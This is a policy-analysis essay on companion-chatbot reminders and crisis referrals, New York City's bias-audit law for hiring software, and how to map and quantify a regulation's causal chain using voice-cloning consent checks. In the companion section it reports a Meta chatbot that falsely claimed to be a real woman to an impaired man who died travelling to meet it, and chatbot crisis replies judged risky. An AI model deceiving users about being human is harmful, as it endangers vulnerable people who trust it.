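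In a study described in the Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025), users of AI companions said they felt closer to the companion than to a close human friend, though less close than to a family member. Knowing that the companion is a machine may even help the bond form, because people expect a machine not to judge them or gossip. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) reports that this expectation encourages users to disclose more, which strengthens the relationship and their reliance on it.

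This evidence is less of a problem for Bores's version, which assumes that users already know the chatbot isn't human. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a similar tension, in which users know a chatbot is programmed and still attribute intentions to it. But that doesn't show that reminding users weakens their attachment. When Sewell Setzer, the Florida teenager whose mother later sued, was using Character.AI, the app already displayed a line above its chats saying that everything the characters said was made up.

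### What drives loneliness and dependence

In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations.

The differences between the randomly assigned groups were modest. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to leave them less emotionally dependent. Voice at first seemed better than text on both loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

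The finding that drew the most attention was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with other people. This is only a correlation. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a short daily minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether people would have been less lonely without one. The trial didn't test reminders either. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, so they would have needed more than a month to accumulate three hours of use.

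A smaller trial did include people without a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. People with a stronger desire for social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. This slightly supports the reminder theory, because a notice might make a chatbot seem less human. But nobody randomised how human the chatbot seemed, so the desire for connection could explain both why people saw it as human and why they reported larger effects. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, according to a summary of the trial in *AI Companions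 as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

Companion chatbots seem to relieve loneliness briefly. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found that people felt less lonely just after using one, largely because they felt heard. The relief may not build up over time. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which college students who texted a random fellow student every day became less lonely over time, while those who chatted daily with a supportive chatbot did not. A study that followed more than 2,000 people for a year, reported by 404 Media, found that chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later chatbot use, though both effects were small. If loneliness brings people back to chatbots, it is hard to see how a reminder that the chatbot is not human would help.

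Changing how the chatbot behaves looks more promising. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from warm and relationship-seeking to cold and formal. They adjusted the model's internal activity directly instead of instructing it, so participants could not easily talk a cold version into being affectionate. They assigned people to the versions and followed them over time. Attachment was strongest with a moderately relationship-seeking version. Design therefore affects attachment, but making a companion slightly less gushing could make it more appealing. Most of the twelve state laws have begun to regulate design for minors, for example by requiring reasonable measures against reward points that prolong use.

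### Could a reminder do harm?

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Campos-Castillo argued in February 2026 that mandatory reminders may be useless or harmful. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary of their argument, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, reminding people that the chatbot is a machine may encourage them to confide in it more and so become more attached. Reminders may also sadden an isolated person whose only support is the chatbot. In extreme cases, a reminder might lead someone who wants to join the companion in its own reality to become suicidal.

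The paper is an opinion piece that draws on earlier studies, and none of its evidence comes from an experiment with reminders. Its claims are not equally well supported. Researchers have repeatedly found people who know a chatbot is not human and are attached to it anyway. Some users describe sadness at depending on a machine, but their accounts don't show that a reminder would deepen it. The argument about suicide rests on a few deaths, including that of a young person whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot. Campos-Castillo also mentions two teenagers who had written "I will shift", a phrase from an online community about moving to alternate realities. She accepts that outside stress may explain both the interest in shifting and the chatbot use.

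Bores and the critics both assume that repeating something a user already knows will change how the user feels. Bores expects this to loosen the attachment, while the critics expect it to hurt. If users stop noticing the message, neither will happen. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested risk warnings inside ChatGPT and Claude, cites computer security research in which people paid less and less attention to repeated warnings. Participants in the *Safety Nudges* study saw warnings for only about a week, and it did not establish whether their behaviour changed afterwards.

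Nobody seems to have published a trial of the not-human reminder itself yet. The risk of distress is a good reason to let companies postpone a reminder during a painful conversation, but it is too speculative to justify abandoning reminders altogether. However, lonely people, who are most exposed to the risk, are common among users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a sample of companion users in which 90% were lonely, a far higher share than among comparable students.

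### Referring people in crisis

The crisis protocol needs fewer steps to prevent harm than the reminder does, and none of them requires users to change their minds about what a chatbot is. The software must detect that a user may be suicidal, avoid producing harmful replies and direct the user to help. The user must then accept the help, and it must work.

Companies clearly needed to improve at the early steps. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a test in which researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps and judged over half the replies unhelpful or risky. Experts consulted for *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that Wysa and Replika took too long to recognise crises and needed the user to state the danger directly. Today's models are much more capable than those tested, so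 the figures are probably out of date, but a legal duty still matters for small companion apps that run cheap models.

Detecting suicidal intent produces many false alarms because such intent is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 150 in every 100,000, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among 100,000 users, a detector that caught 90% of these people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented) would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so only about one flag in eight would be right. That is acceptable if flagged users are shown a hotline number, but much less so if the company calls the police.

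The weaker step is getting people to use a crisis service once they have been referred to it. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) ran a randomised trial on Koko, a mental health app, of ways to get people in crisis to use such services. Only about a fifth said they were very likely to use the services the app suggested, and many said they just wanted to chat. A short automated exchange about what was holding them back raised reported use of crisis services by 23% among those who answered a follow-up. Fewer than half answered, and the trial did not measure suicide attempts. This is still stronger evidence than there is for the reminder, and it suggests that giving people only a phone number misses much of the opportunity to get them help.

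Adam Raine's case suggests that repeating the number may not be enough either. Oregon's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the company to follow clinical best practice in deciding what the chatbot does next if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. The law does not define the "additional intervention" it requires, so a company could still do very little.

From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The number will rise if more users are suicidal, if the app grows or if the detector becomes more sensitive, and it won't show whether anyone called. Asking a sample of users a follow-up question, as in the Koko trial, would be more informative.

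### The confused minority

The best defence of reminders is that they take almost no effort to add and protect the few people who mistake a chatbot for a human. Reuters reported on one such person in 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey with cognitive problems after a stroke. He died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was a real woman. Young children and people with delusions may be at similar risk, though nobody knows how many users make this mistake.

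For this group, a notice at the start of a chat makes more sense than one after three hours, but the chatbot can undo it by claiming to be human a minute later. Washington's law requires reasonable measures to prevent such claims, which would have addressed Wongbandue's case more directly than any timed reminder. California's rule for adults also seems meant to prevent confusion, but it applies only if a reasonable person would be misled, which could exclude the people who most need the notice.

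Researchers could settle much of this with a trial that randomly assigns companion users to a not-human notice, an equally long message suggesting a break, or no message. The break message would show whether any benefit comes from the content of the notice or just from the interruption. The results would support the defence of the notice if it left fewer people mistaken about the chatbot, if the people it corrected then did fewer dangerous things, such as sending money or travelling to meet it, and if isolated users who already knew were no more distressed. Researchers would have to screen for confusion first, because if 2% of users were confused, a trial of 1,000 people would include only about 20 of them. New York does not prescribe the exact wording of its notice, so companies could start by comparing different versions there without waiting for a change in the law.

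## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. The city has enforced it since July 2023, so researchers and government auditors have had more than three years to examine it. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as an effort to combat discrimination in hiring. The law's policy lever is a published statistic about how the software treats different groups.

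### What employers must do

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out three duties for employers. Before an employer uses software to assess candidates for a New York job or promotion, an independent auditor must have checked the software for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the software, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the software will assess. The software's maker has no duties under the law. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

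*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes how bias audits are supposed to reduce discrimination. Applicants can avoid employers whose tools look biased. Employers also risk a lawsuit or scrutiny from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, if an audit result is bad. These pressures should lead employers to buy fairer hiring software or stop using it, and lead vendors to compete on fairness.

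### The impact ratio

For software that selects people, the auditor works out what fraction of each group it selected, then divides that by the fraction for the most selected group. Suppose it selects 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 20 of 100 from another:

- selection rates: 30/100 = 0.30 and 20/100 = 0.20
- impact ratio for the second group: 0.20 / 0.30 ≈ 0.67

This ratio is below the 0.8 needed to satisfy the federal 80% rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. With groups this small, a gap of ten people would occur by chance more than one time in ten. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

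Much hiring software scores applicants instead of selecting them. For such software, the auditor compares the fraction of each group that scored above the median, but employers set their own cut-offs. If two groups have 100 applicants each and 50 in each score above the median, the ratio of the two fractions is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them come from one group, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.33.

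Even an accurate ratio doesn't explain why the software selects one group less often. The software may have penalised career breaks that have nothing to do with the job, or one group may have had fewer applicants with a licence the job requires. US law often allows a selection method that disadvantages a group if the employer can show that the job requires it, but the audit doesn't examine whether it does. The ratio also doesn't measure how well the software chooses candidates, so software that picked people at random would get an excellent ratio.

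The required audit covers only sex and race or ethnicity, so it doesn't measure bias by age or disability. A ratio for disability would be hard to interpret, because a video interview tool might fail deaf applicants but treat wheelchair users well, and many applicants don't disclose a disability.

### The search for audits

Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits and notices as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit report.

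A missing report does not prove a violation, so these numbers may overstate how many employers broke the law. An employer may not use such software, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover the way it uses it. It may have emailed the notice to applicants, which the students could not see because they did not apply. It may also have put the report somewhere obscure, or be hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

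Many of those employers could be right. Under the city's rules, the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview 45% is not covered, even though the score can still decide who gets the job. Another employer using the same software would be covered if it gave the score the most weight.

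The Cornell sample was mostly employers that hire graduates for professional jobs, and the law was only a few months old at the time. A search over a longer period gave similar results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) looked for every audit published up to November 2024 and found 116, spread over 44 reports. The companies included only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

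### What the published audits leave out

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit but did not publish it.

Gerchick and colleagues report that 53% of the audits they found had at least one ratio below 0.8. The reports in the Cornell study contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios were low and were spread randomly across reports, about half of the reports would contain at least one, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. An employer could describe a report with one low ratio out of 30 as 97% clean or as showing possible discrimination.

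Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the city does not let auditors infer either. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change a group's selection rate. Suppose the software selected *s* of the *n* known members of a group, and *x* other applicants are of unknown background. In the extreme case where all *x* belong to the group, its true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

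If the software selects 30 of 100 people in one group and 27 of 100 in another, the ratio of their selection rates is a reassuring 0.9. But if another 50 applicants, whose group is unknown, all belonged to the second group, its rate could be anywhere from 27/150 to 77/150, and the ratio from 0.6 to 1.7. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

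Some audits do not describe the employer's own hiring. The rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same software, and to use test data when there is too little real data. At least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how the software treats real people. Auditors can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

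### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city relied on complaints and received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly violating the law.

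The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 had already published an audit, so no review of them would have caught an employer that published nothing.

The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak because the department had hardly looked for violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits every year, and ask for demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate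 the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has had a new commissioner for about ten months, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. He has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and his early focus includes algorithmic decisions. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. These changes make enforcement more likely but do not alter what Local Law 144 requires of employers.

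### Which failures enforcement could fix

The lost phone calls and careless reviews are failures of implementation that a better-run department could correct. Reliance on complaints is also partly a fault in the theory, because an applicant who never received a notice usually has no idea that software was involved and so doesn't know to complain. The department could look for violations itself. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave it no power to do so, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that it did.

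The theory behind the definition of covered software is flawed because the drafters assumed that employers would identify themselves, despite having strong reasons not to. More inspectors would help only with employers that misdescribe how they use a score. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how much weight employers say they give the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the city before using the software. With both changes, a missing report would be evidence of a violation.

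The most serious fault in the theory is that Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on a bad ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 every year and keep using the software without violating the statute. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, but they would deter the employer only if it feared that somebody would use them.

Applicants can't put much pressure on employers either. The students often clicked through 17 or more pages without finding the documents, and none of the published reports explained the numbers well enough to guide a decision. The reports also contained nothing about the bias of human recruiters, so an applicant could not tell whether avoiding the software would help. Someone who needs a job may apply regardless of the ratio.

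Fear of lawsuits discourages publication. An employer that hides a bad audit risks at most $547,500 a year in fines for a single continuing violation, while one that publishes it may be giving evidence to people who will sue for much more. Higher fines or legal protection for employers that publish could encourage publication, although legal protection might deprive victims of the evidence they need.

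Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum ratio, even a blunt one. A minimum would create a duty to act, but companies already reach the 80% mark by discarding useful data, and a legal minimum would encourage more of that. A better rule would require an employer with a low ratio to find the cause, then either show that the job requires the hiring method or stop using it.

### Has discrimination fallen?

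Nobody knows whether the law has reduced hiring discrimination, and the published audits aren't enough to tell. There are no comparable audits from before July 2023, and employers with bad results can withhold them. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those seemed to reuse data from the same period as the earlier report. The audits also cover only the software, not what recruiters do afterwards.

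Researchers could instead send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, but they would need a very large number. Suppose employers call back 10% of white applicants and 8% of equally qualified Black applicants (invented rates), and the law halves that gap. Researchers would need about 400,000 applications to detect the change reliably by comparing New York with another city before and after the law. Half of those applications would have to have been sent before the law took effect, which is no longer possible.

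A more practical study would use the records of employers that dropped the software only in New York to compare how applicants from different groups fared with recruiters alone and with the software. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had done this, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others that had become wary of the tools even without enforcement. If recruiters were more biased than the software, the law would have made hiring less fair even though it reduced algorithmic discrimination.

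### What defenders say

Defenders of the law can point out that almost nobody published audits of hiring software before it. By late 2024 at least 11 organisations were carrying them out, and the flaws in their work are now public enough for people to fix them. Despite their criticism, Wright and colleagues think the law's most useful effect may be that managers have to ask what their software does and whether they need it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, draw lessons from the law for other cities and states, though their firm sells a tool for complying with it.

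This is a good defence of the law as an experiment but a weaker one of leaving it unchanged, since a poor audit can do harm by reassuring people. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not seem to report how many applicants were in each group. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so an employer can look for an undemanding auditor.

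### Mobley v. Workday

A discrimination suit can cover people and companies that the audit law does not. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). New York's audits cover race but not age or disability, and the city places no duty on vendors such as Workday. A court can also award damages and order a company to change its conduct.

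The case against Workday has moved slowly. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In November Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action that could include millions of applicants. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the company's arguments, which the court will hear on 9 March 2027.

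Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the company handed over did not include applicants' ages.

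The audit law could have helped with part of this dispute. If employers everywhere had to tell applicants when software scored them and keep a record of each score, the two sides would not be arguing about who was scored. They would still need the applicants' ages, which New York's audits do not collect.

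## Writing out a proposal's causal chain and putting numbers on it

New York's lawmakers could have found some of the audit law's weaknesses before they passed it. If they had written down what employers, vendors and applicants must do differently for discrimination to fall, they would have noticed that the law doesn't require an employer who sees a bad ratio to act. Writing out a causal chain like this takes an afternoon and needs no data. Putting numbers on it is harder because many of them will be guesses, but even guesses can help identify which missing fact matters most.

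One example is a proposal to make voice-cloning services verify a speaker's consent before copying their voice. Its sponsors want to cut losses from impersonation fraud, in which someone poses as a relative, boss, support technician or official to get money.

### Working back from the injury

Elmore (1979), in *Backward mapping*, advised policymakers to start with the behaviour that makes a policy necessary and work upwards, asking at each level how much the people there can affect that behaviour and what those people would need in order to do it. Policymakers writing an AI rule can start one step lower, with the injury, which in this case is someone sending money to a fraudster because they believed a voice.

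| What has to happen, starting from the injury | Who has to do what | Sign that the step failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people lose money to impostors | People who would have paid keep their money | Complaints about cloned voices fall, but total impersonation losses don't |
| A fraudster without a clone can't get the money another way | Fraudsters give up instead of sending a text message or acting the part | The same bank accounts turn up in complaints that mention no cloned voice |
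| The fraudster can't get a clone elsewhere | Fraudsters don't switch to a downloadable model or a service outside the law's reach | Investigators trace new recordings to tools the rule doesn't cover |
| The service refuses to clone the voice | Engineers install a check that compares the recording with a live speaker | Testers clone a stranger's voice from a public video |
| The regulator finds the services that don't check | Staff test the services regularly | A year passes without a test |

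In the last column, sponsors have to state in advance what failure at each step would look like. If they can't, they won't be able to tell later whether the theory was wrong or the enforcement was poor.

Government agencies more often draw a logic model, which runs forwards from resources to activities, outputs and outcomes. Here the resources would be the regulator's staff and budget, the activities writing the rule and inspecting services, the output the number of services with a consent check, and the outcome less fraud. This format is useful for managing an existing programme, because it lists what the agency needs to buy and count, but it is poor for deciding whether to have the programme. The arrow from "services with a consent check" to "less fraud" hides two of the five steps in the table, both of which depend on fraudsters. A logic model also starts with the lever already chosen,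 whereas someone working back from the payment comes across the bank and the phone company first.

A causal chain that holds in one place may fail in another. Williams (2018), in *External Validity and Policy Adaptation*, suggests "mechanism mapping", which means checking each step of a policy's theory against the local conditions it depends on. A consent rule might work in a country where fraudsters mostly use domestic services with a known address, while an identical rule fails in a neighbouring country where fraudsters use foreign services.

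### Multiplying the links

The steps in the table correspond to the five links of the causal chain, so an analyst can estimate the rule's effect by multiplying:

fraction of harm prevented = pathway share × coverage × compliance × (1 − displacement) × (1 − residual harm)

Suppose cloned voices account for 20% of losses from impersonation fraud, 60% of those losses involve services that the rule binds, and 70% of these involve services that install a check that works. Half of the fraudsters whom a check stops get a clone elsewhere, and a fifth of the remaining losses happen anyway by other means. All five numbers are invented. Out of every $1,000 lost to impersonation fraud:

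- $200 involves a cloned voice
- $120 involves a clone from a service the rule binds
- $84 involves a service that now has a working check
- $42 is left after half of the activity moves to other tools
- $33.60 is left after fraudsters take a fifth of that without a clone

The rule therefore prevents about 3.4% of the losses, even though none of the five inputs looks hopeless by itself. If no fraudster switched tools, the rule would prevent 6.7%. If fraudsters usually succeeded without a clone, so that residual harm was 0.8 instead of 0.2, it would prevent only 0.84%.

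Each factor applies only to the losses that remain after the factors before it, and it is measured in money rather than in number of companies. If nine services out of ten install a check, compliance looks like 0.9, but fraudsters will tend to move to the tenth. If that service makes 70% of the clones used in fraud, compliance is at most 0.3.

The analyst also has to avoid counting the same evasion twice. A fraudster who switches to a downloadable model counts under displacement, while one who stops using a cloned voice and instead sobs over a bad phone line counts under residual harm. The formula has no separate factor for how well a check works, so the analyst has to count a check that fraudsters can easily beat as non-compliance, even if the regulator is satisfied with it.

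### Replacing guesses with published figures

The best public data on losses come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which totals complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Three of its categories consist mainly of impersonation: business email compromise ($3.05 billion), in which a fraudster often poses as an executive or supplier; fake technical support ($2.13 billion); and government impersonation ($798 million). Together they come to about $6 billion, so with the invented inputs, a consent check would save about $200 million a year.

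The pathway share now looks far too high. In 2025 the FBI for the first time reported losses in complaints that mention AI, which totaled $893 million across all crime types, mostly from investment fraud. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), AI-related complaints accounted for about $30 million of the losses from business email compromise. PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* gives $19.5 million for technical support fraud. Together, these amounts are about 1% of all losses in the two categories. If 1% is the right share for cloned voices, the rule would prevent 0.17% of losses from impersonation fraud, or $10 million a year.

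But 1% could be too low or too high. The FBI says its AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. A victim who never realises that a voice was fake won't mention AI. The share could be too high because the AI-related complaints also include fraud with AI-written emails or fake pictures, which a consent check for voices would not affect. Losses from government impersonation nearly doubled from $406 million in 2024, and MeriTalk reports that some impostors used AI-generated voice messages, but not how many. The Federal Trade Commission, which sorts fraud differently, counted $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostors in 2024, but it didn't separate out cloned voices either.

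Sponsors could make the percentage look better by narrowing the target harm. For example, they could count only losses to calls that use a cloned voice to impersonate a relative in distress, the scam most people associate with voice cloning. The pathway share would then be 1 by definition, and with the other invented inputs the rule would prevent 17% of the harm. However, PPC Land puts losses from these calls at just over $5 million in 2025, so the rule would save less than $1 million. A proposal should therefore always state the amount of harm as well as the fraction.

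Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) provides a baseline for compliance from before any such rule. It found that four of six companies did not take basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked users to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript asked for a recorded consent statement, which Consumer Reports found easy to get around, and Resemble AI's safeguard wasn't foolproof either.

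These results are more useful for drafting the rule than for filling in the formula. Nobody has published how much fraud each company's voices are used for, so "four out of six" can't be turned into a share of losses. There are also no published figures for displacement or residual harm. But if the law accepted a ticked box as verification, most of these companies would comply on the first day without changing anything, so the compliance factor would be close to zero.

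### Which link to study first

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. A link deserves study if its plausible values are far apart and the difference would change the decision. The next table varies one input at a time and leaves the others at their original values. The ranges are rough judgements, except for the lowest pathway share, which comes from the FBI's figures.

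| Link | Range | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway share | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.17% to 5.0% |
| Coverage | 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.2% to 4.5% |
| Compliance | 0.4 to 0.9 | 1.9% to 4.3% |
| Displacement | 0.9 to 0 | 0.67% to 6.7% |
| Residual harm | 0.8 to 0.1 | 0.84% to 3.8% |

Suppose the checks would cost services and their honest customers $60 million a year (also invented). The rule would then have to prevent at least 1% of the $6 billion in losses to be worthwhile. Pathway share, displacement and residual harm can each push the result below 1% within their ranges, but coverage and compliance can't, so a legislature could leave those two estimates until later.

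Researchers should measure pathway share first. If it is 1%, even a rule that every service obeyed and no fraudster evaded would only just break even, and there would be no point in studying the other links. Pathway share is also probably the easiest link to measure, because researchers can ask victims about calls that have already happened, whereas displacement mostly becomes visible after a rule takes effect. A survey should include many older people, because they suffered $352 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, according to AARP, an American organisation for people over 50.

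In this example, more precise compliance figures would be among the least useful data to collect, although analysts usually focus most on compliance because agencies keep records of it.

### When the formula misleads

A lever may reduce the same harm in more than one way. Fraudsters also use cloned voices to get past banks' voice-recognition systems, so a consent check might prevent some account theft in which no person is deceived. If that theft counts as part of the target harm, the analyst should run the formula separately for each pathway and add the results. The total is correct only if no loss is counted under two pathways.

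Some policy levers work only in combination. Watermarks in cloned speech and watermark detectors in phones, for example, do nothing to stop phone fraud without each other. The formula gives each measure a score of zero, so a legislature that assessed them one at a time would reject both, although together they might prevent a lot of fraud. Analysts should score packages of measures as well as individual ones.

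Stopping half of all fraud attempts prevents roughly half of the losses, but stopping half of the attempts at a catastrophic attack may barely reduce the risk, because one success is enough. Suppose ten groups each have an independent 50% chance of carrying out a devastating attack. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%. A rule that stops five of the groups lowers it to 1 − 0.5^5, or 96.9%, which cuts the risk by only 3%. If each group's chance were 1% instead, the same rule would cut the risk almost in half, so the answer depends on a probability that nobody can observe. The formula also leaves out the value of delay, which is much of what compute thresholds offer.

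The formula counts the harm a lever prevents but leaves out any harm it causes. For example, some people who have lost their voice to illness use old recordings to build a synthetic version of it. A rule requiring a spoken consent statement would block those who can't read one out, unless it made an exception for them. Displacement can also do harm if fraudsters move to a tool that keeps no records for the police. An analyst has to estimate these harms separately and subtract them from the harm prevented.

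### Do long chains usually fail?

The idea that many steps make success unlikely became famous through *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published in 1973), a study of a failed federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. The US Economic Development Administration was to pay for an aircraft hangar and terminal, and the company that leased the terminal was to expand and hire minority workers. The money was available, local officials seemed to be in favour and there was little open conflict. Yet after several years, almost nothing had been built, according to *The EDA in Oakland*, a later article on the case. It quotes the book's verdict that the causes of failure "were of a prosaic and everyday character".

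Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements that the project needed. If each had an independent 80% chance of being reached, the chance of reaching all 70 would be 0.8^70, or about one in six million. Even at 99% each, the project would be slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, replied that the arithmetic leaves out what officials ordinarily do. They can ask again after a refusal. If each request has an 80% chance of success, allowing up to three independent requests raises the chance of getting a given agreement to 99.2%, and the chance of getting all 70 from one in six million to 57%. Officials can also negotiate several agreements as a package. Seven packages with an 80% chance each would all succeed 21% of the time. Once some important participants have joined, others want to join too, so the agreements are not independent. Officials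 can also simplify the policy so that it needs fewer agreements.

Alexander's *Improbable Implementation* (1989) added that the original probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fits only one special kind of implementation. Sabatier's *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Implementation Research* (1986) points out that the early pessimism also rested mostly on single cases. The invented inputs for the consent check have no empirical basis either, which is a good reason to use the formula for choosing what to study and not for forecasting.

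Bowen's reply is convincing for the parts of a chain that depend on cooperation. A regulator that can't persuade a service to install a check this year can try again next year, and if the largest services adopt a common check, smaller ones may follow. But repeated attempts also help fraudsters get around the checks. Suppose ten services each catch 90% of unauthorised recordings. If their errors are independent, a fraudster who tries all ten has a 65% chance of getting a clone from at least one (1 − 0.9^10). If all ten use the same check and make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 10%, but anyone who finds a trick that beats the check can use it on all ten.

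### Ways to comply without reducing the harm

Before adopting a proposal, its sponsors can take each regulated actor in turn and list how it could obey the text without reducing the harm. It helps to give this job to someone who is paid to think like the company's lawyer. For the consent check, a voice-cloning service could:

- count a ticked box as verification
- accept a spoken consent statement without comparing it with the voice in the recording
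- verify the account holder once and then let the account clone anyone
- leave the check to resellers who use the service through their own apps
- stop offering "cloning" but let users adjust a stock voice until it sounds like the target

Each entry can be addressed by changing the draft. The first two no longer apply if the rule requires a result instead of a procedure, for example that independent testers using public recordings must fail to clone a stranger's voice in at least 95% of attempts. Such a test is feasible, since Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that the Consumer Reports researchers could "easily create" clones from publicly accessible audio with four of the six products. The draft also needs to say who is responsible, to fix the reseller problem, and to define cloning more broadly, to fix the stock-voice problem.

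*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) gives a longer, hypothetical example of the same exercise. A regulator requires bias audits and human oversight for high-risk hiring and credit systems. Companies respond by dividing each decision among a filter, a recommendation program and a human reviewer, none of which counts as high-risk by itself. Discrimination arises from how the parts interact, and the reviewer mostly sees candidates the filter has already chosen. Small companies that can't afford such arrangements leave the market. The example isn't evidence that companies behave this way, but a drafter could use it to add a requirement to audit the whole decision.

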